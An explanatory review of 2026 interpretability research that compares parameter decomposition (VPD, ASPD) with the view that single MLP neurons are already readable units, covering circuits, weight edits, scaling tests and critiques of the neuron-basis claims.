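Unlike the attribution graphs built from transcoders, VPD can help to explain why one token attends to another, because it splits the matrices that determine attention. Leaving out scaling and position, a head's attention score between a token with activation x and an earlier token with activation y is

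Σ (v_c · x)(u_c · u_k)(v_k · y),

summed over every pair of a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent k. In the model's second layer, VPD used only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs.

One pair of query and key subcomponents accounts for much of the layer's attention to recent tokens. Both subcomponents are important at more than 96% of positions, and their interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had shown it. Removing any other query subcomponent had little effect.

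The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, which directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. A head-by-head analysis would split each of these behaviours across several heads and mix the behaviours within each head. The team studied only a few behaviours in detail, mostly in this layer.

### Six parts or 150?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce this prediction and found one with six. Four carry information about gender forward from "princess", and two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

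The six subcomponents are enough to predict "her" on their own, but the model also needs others to suppress competing predictions. When an adversary could restore any of the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A new search that included the adversary found a set of 150 subcomponents that kept the probability at 0.443.

In a forum post narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), VPD's developers write that such results cast doubt on most other methods for finding small circuits in a network. The concern is reasonable for any method that tests a circuit only by removing everything else at once. However, their own graph of 150 parts is also incomplete as an explanation. It shows how strongly the parts influence one another on one prompt, but not how the nonlinear functions combine them, and nobody could compute the output from the graph alone.

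### Editing one part by hand

Subcomponents are part of the model's weights, so changing one edits the model directly. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They redirected one to write strongly towards the token "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The edit worked, with some side effects. The team compared it with LoRA, a standard way to train a small change to a model's weights. A LoRA trained on 10 examples changed nearby text less than the manual edit did but changed other text more. One trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both. The team had picked this task because its subcomponents were unusually specific. The experiment shows that the decomposition can be used to make a predictable edit with little data, but conventional training works better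 when there are enough examples.

### Cost and the importance network

The network that predicts importance is an eight-layer transformer of width 2,048. Including its input and output layers, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it describes. Unlike the language model, it can also use later tokens when it processes the current one.

Such a powerful network could do some of the computation itself by choosing which subcomponents to leave on. The adversary limits this, because a choice that works only when all the other subcomponents are off gets a high loss. But the tests with more optimisation steps show that this protection is incomplete. The subcomponents also don't explain how the importance network chooses, so a researcher who relies on them also relies on a second network that nobody has interpreted.

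Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for each transcoder. Training the importance network alone took about twice as much compute as training the language model, if we estimate compute roughly as weights multiplied by tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger importance networks, and deeper models may also need more adversarial steps.

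### Does it work on larger models?

The same forum post describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but an outside test published in September 2026 was less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) used VPD to decompose one matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. VPD's parts scored 0.37, 0.20 and 0.22 respectively on an intruder test where guessing scores 0.20. Removing the parts that most affected a chosen SAE latent was no more precise than removing random parts on any of the three models.

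VPD was trained on about 2 billion tokens per matrix with the same loss weights on all three models, although its developers say that the weight on importance often needs tuning. A variant that adjusted this weight automatically still scored only 0.25 and 0.24 on the two larger models, so poor tuning probably doesn't fully explain the low scores. The editing test also favours methods that reconstruct the matrix's own output, because it measures effects on latents trained on that output, whereas VPD aims to preserve only the model's final predictions. The results show that VPD does not transfer easily to larger models, but not that a fuller attempt would fail.

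Cao and colleagues propose a rival method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), in which each rank-one part switches on and off with one latent of a sparse dictionary. They train the parts to reproduce the matrix's output and the dictionary to reconstruct the residual stream. ASPD scored 0.57 to 0.68 on the intruder test, and its edits were about three to seven times as precise as random ones. But the parts don't have to add up to the original weights or keep working under every combination of ablations. The researchers left out these requirements because adding them to other methods had mixed or negative effects on their test results. ASPD's parts are easier to interpret and edit, but without these requirements they could reproduce the matrix's output through a different computation, as a transcoder can.

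They also show that a transcoder for a single matrix is a special case of their approach. A latent with encoder direction v and decoder direction u contributes ReLU(v · x)u, the same as a rank-one part uvᵀ that is active when v · x is positive. A description written in terms of weights is therefore not necessarily faithful. The case for VPD's faithfulness rests on its requirements that the parts add up to the real weights and that the unimportant parts can be removed in any combination.

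Another way to reduce the compute required is to decompose less of the model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey say that scaling the full method to large models takes a lot of resources and is risky. Their version finds only the parts that process chosen inputs, from a single prompt to a large subtask, and groups everything else into one large component. They report finding reproducible circuits in language models trained on the Pile and extracting a submodel that handles only CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This could make larger models practical to study, but it doesn't produce the complete list of parts that the full method aims for, and researchers have to decide in advance which inputs matter.

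## Are single neurons good enough as units?

In 2026 several groups argued that the neurons inside MLP layers are already usable units, whereas dictionary learning and parameter decomposition assume that researchers have to transform a network before they can read it. Small sets of neurons can control some behaviours about as well as equally small sets of SAE latents, and newer tools find one main meaning in far more neurons than older tools did. But a neuron's main meaning describes only part of what it does, and even if MLP neurons were readable, the rest of the network could still use superposition.

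### Circuits made of neurons

Earlier work on circuits, the sets of parts that together produce one behaviour, compared SAE latents with the entries of an MLP's output. Those entries aren't strictly neurons, because the MLP has already mixed its neurons into the coordinates of the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the values just before this mixing.

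Their main test is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should score "have" above "has". They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and public SAEs for the same model. For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the neurons or latents on 300 sentence pairs, each with one singular and one plural subject. They then tested the top-ranked ones on 40 new pairs.

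Let m be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(M) comes from the intact model, m(C) from keeping the circuit and setting all other neurons to their average values, and m(∅) from setting every neuron to its average. Completeness uses the same formula, but sets only the circuit's own neurons to their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 for the intact model and 0 with every neuron averaged. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9, and if removing it leaves 0.2, its completeness is 0.05.

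Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents when Arora and colleagues ranked the parts with integrated gradients, the method LIB uses for its edges. This difference disappeared with a newer ranking method, RelP, which treats most nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when it calculates gradients. RelP therefore needs one backward pass, where integrated gradients took ten. Each neuron in a gated MLP is still a product of two quantities. Multiplying each quantity by its gradient would count the neuron's output twice, as in the earlier integrated gradients example, so RelP halves the gradient. With this ranking, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores. Neurons were also competitive with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

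These are simple grammatical templates, and the comparison did not include transcoders or SAEs trained on the neurons themselves, which might give smaller circuits. The tests also set all the other neurons to their averages at once. Bushnaq and colleagues' six-part circuit for "her" passed a similar test but failed when an adversary chose which parts to restore. A circuit with few neurons can also still have many connections. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

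To find out whether such circuits are readable, they repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. RelP picked out 257 neurons, 23 of which had descriptions that were particularly meaningful for the task. These fell into six groups, much like those Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Suppressing four of the other groups also changed the answer as expected, but suppressing the group for the word "state" did not change the top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

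That is good evidence for the one neuron, but the six groups leave out the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### V shapes and recursive generalisation

Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), makes the much broader claim that most neurons have one main job. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made one InceptionV1 neuron, which responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, the standard example of polysemanticity. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times, it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The inactive cases are important because anyone can invent a label that fits a known list of active examples, but this label also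 predicts which images won't activate the neuron. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

The 2020 paper also described a car detector whose signal spread into neurons that detect dogs. It suggested that the network was storing the car among unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

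Instead of superposition, Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and branches into related ones as it learns. One language model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last meanings look unrelated, but each step makes sense. Under superposition, unrelated properties share a neuron because they rarely occur together. Some neurons may also seem to mix unrelated meanings only because the observer doesn't know what the inputs have in common. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example from the essay in which a neuron fired on "pr", base64 strings and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

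His most direct evidence against superposition comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons to be easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, neurons in smaller networks should each respond to more unrelated things. He reports that they instead became broader, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specific ones.

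Gorton's results for early layers of the original InceptionV1 fit this account less easily because her SAEs had latents for curves at angles that no known neuron covered. Perhaps neurons for neighbouring angles fire together on the angles in between, and the SAE learned a latent for that combination. If so, whether the combination is a unit depends on whether later layers use it.

### From 1.7% to 90%

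The essay and the reporting on it contain three percentages that are easy to mistake for a trend.

| Share | Model | What researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons | Neurons that passed an automated test of their explanations in 2023 |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 neurons | Neurons with one main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job |

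The 1.7% comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. The team had language models write and test explanations of neurons, as Cunningham's group later did for latents, and scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. According to Cammarata, 1.7% was the result on the project's most generous measure. The 70% instead counts neurons that appear to have one main meaning. A neuron that fires mainly on legal text, but with unpredictable strength, could count toward the 70% and still fail the 2023 test.

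The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't mean the neurons became cleaner, because both figures come from the same network. Better tools and the changed criterion each explain part of the rise, but we can't tell from the two figures how much each contributed. Sampling error is a minor problem by comparison, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. Mowshowitz also warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

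The 90% figure comes from a different model and counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. The distinction matters in the gated MLPs of recent language models, where a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, but it hardly matters in GPT-2, whose neurons barely go below zero. For example, one neuron in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Counting poles can make this two clean units, whereas counting neurons might make it one polysemantic neuron. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have two such poles, and those two jobs may still be unrelated.

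About 7% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs, and another 2 to 4% have no explanation yet. Cammarata says the exact shares depend on where one sets the thresholds, particularly for weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He treats the 90% figure as a rough indication and calls the audit preliminary.

### The technical paper

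Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper that Cammarata had promised, on 10 November 2026. They mainly ask whether a neuron has only a few functions in the network, and secondarily whether the texts that activate it are similar. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

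AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is lenient. The overly broad label "stop" from Gao and colleagues' example would probably pass, because few random passages contain the word. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could undo.

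Tigges and colleagues also found that the model needs few neurons at a time. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that this test did not prune one expert, which processes every token. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Tigges and colleagues' rule. It needs 12% if all the active neurons are ranked together.

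The group then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of dense models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6. Even if a person can interpret each neuron, a full explanation of what the model computes on one token gets longer as models grow.

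In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron in an expert seems selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router's choices depend much less on which token it receives.

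### Judging a neuron by its output

An MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore looks at what neurons add as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

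Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This weakens the argument against single neurons based on their responses to unrelated inputs, since a neuron can serve one purpose in several contexts. But a neuron that never contributes two unrelated concepts at once could still have more than one meaning, because it could contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

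*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested practical uses of neurons. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. SAE latents had also done worse than simple classifiers at detecting harmful requests, and unlike SAEs, neurons don't require a dictionary.

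### Does "one meaning" mean enough?

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The top examples of random directions can look coherent, which shows that an inventive enough reader can find something in common between almost any two things.

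Cammarata answers that the number of meanings matters less than why they share a neuron. If a neuron has two or three meanings, he suggests treating them as a group, since the network probably processes them similarly. This is a reasonable way to study neurons, but it replaces the claim that a neuron has one meaning with the claim that its meanings are related, which needs its own evidence. Tests like those of Tigges and colleagues help more, because a vague description would predict a neuron's activity poorly.

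According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers may explain part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. Tigges and colleagues respond to a version of this concern by showing that the network depends most on strong activations, which are also the ones they can describe best. But the 2.9% is an average over text, so the loss could still be large on a few inputs, and those may be the ones a safety researcher cares about.

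Even perfect descriptions of single neurons could miss what neurons do in combination. Nanda gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody can check them all. Cammarata expects the work to get easier over time, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. The Dallas circuit gives this some support, although Arora and colleagues already knew which steps to look for.

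### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, the residual stream could still be in superposition. Suppose three such neurons write to a residual stream of width two, in the directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ from the earlier example, which are 120 degrees apart. The stream then holds three features in two dimensions.

Real models have the same mismatch on a larger scale. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons that write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions. Across all layers, the model has 192 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, but at most 1,600 of their output directions can be linearly independent. If most neurons have their own meanings and later layers use those meanings separately, the stream has to be in superposition. Otherwise, many neurons repeat one another or write combinations of a smaller set of properties. Clean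 neurons are therefore not evidence against superposition in the residual stream, and may even be evidence for it.

The residual stream has no privileged neurons, so researchers still need probes, a dictionary or another method to find out what it holds at a given point. Attention has no such neurons either. RelP holds the attention patterns fixed, so a circuit of neurons, like a transcoder graph, doesn't explain why one token attends to another.

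Conversely, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as in the earlier 45-degree example. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* notes that this can also happen when a network represents features nonlinearly.

An experiment could still distinguish recursive generalisation from superposition inside the MLP layers. Researchers would train language models on the same text with several MLP widths, and with several random seeds at each width. They would then ask raters how closely the modes of each multi-mode neuron are related, mixing in random pairs so that the raters don't know which pairs come from the same neuron. If recursive generalisation is the right explanation, neurons in narrower layers should have broader but still related meanings, and similar groupings should recur across seeds. If superposition is the right explanation, narrower layers should have more unrelated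 pairs, the pairs should differ between seeds, and the two modes in a pair should seldom occur together. The trend with width is essential because Lecomte and colleagues showed that random starting weights can put unrelated features on one neuron even when there is room for both.

Cammarata's retrained image classifiers cover part of this design. The audit also needs a control. Researchers could build one by training a network on planted features until it computes more of them than it has neurons. If the audit also found one main job for 90% of the poles in that network, the figure for Qwen3-32B would not be evidence against superposition.
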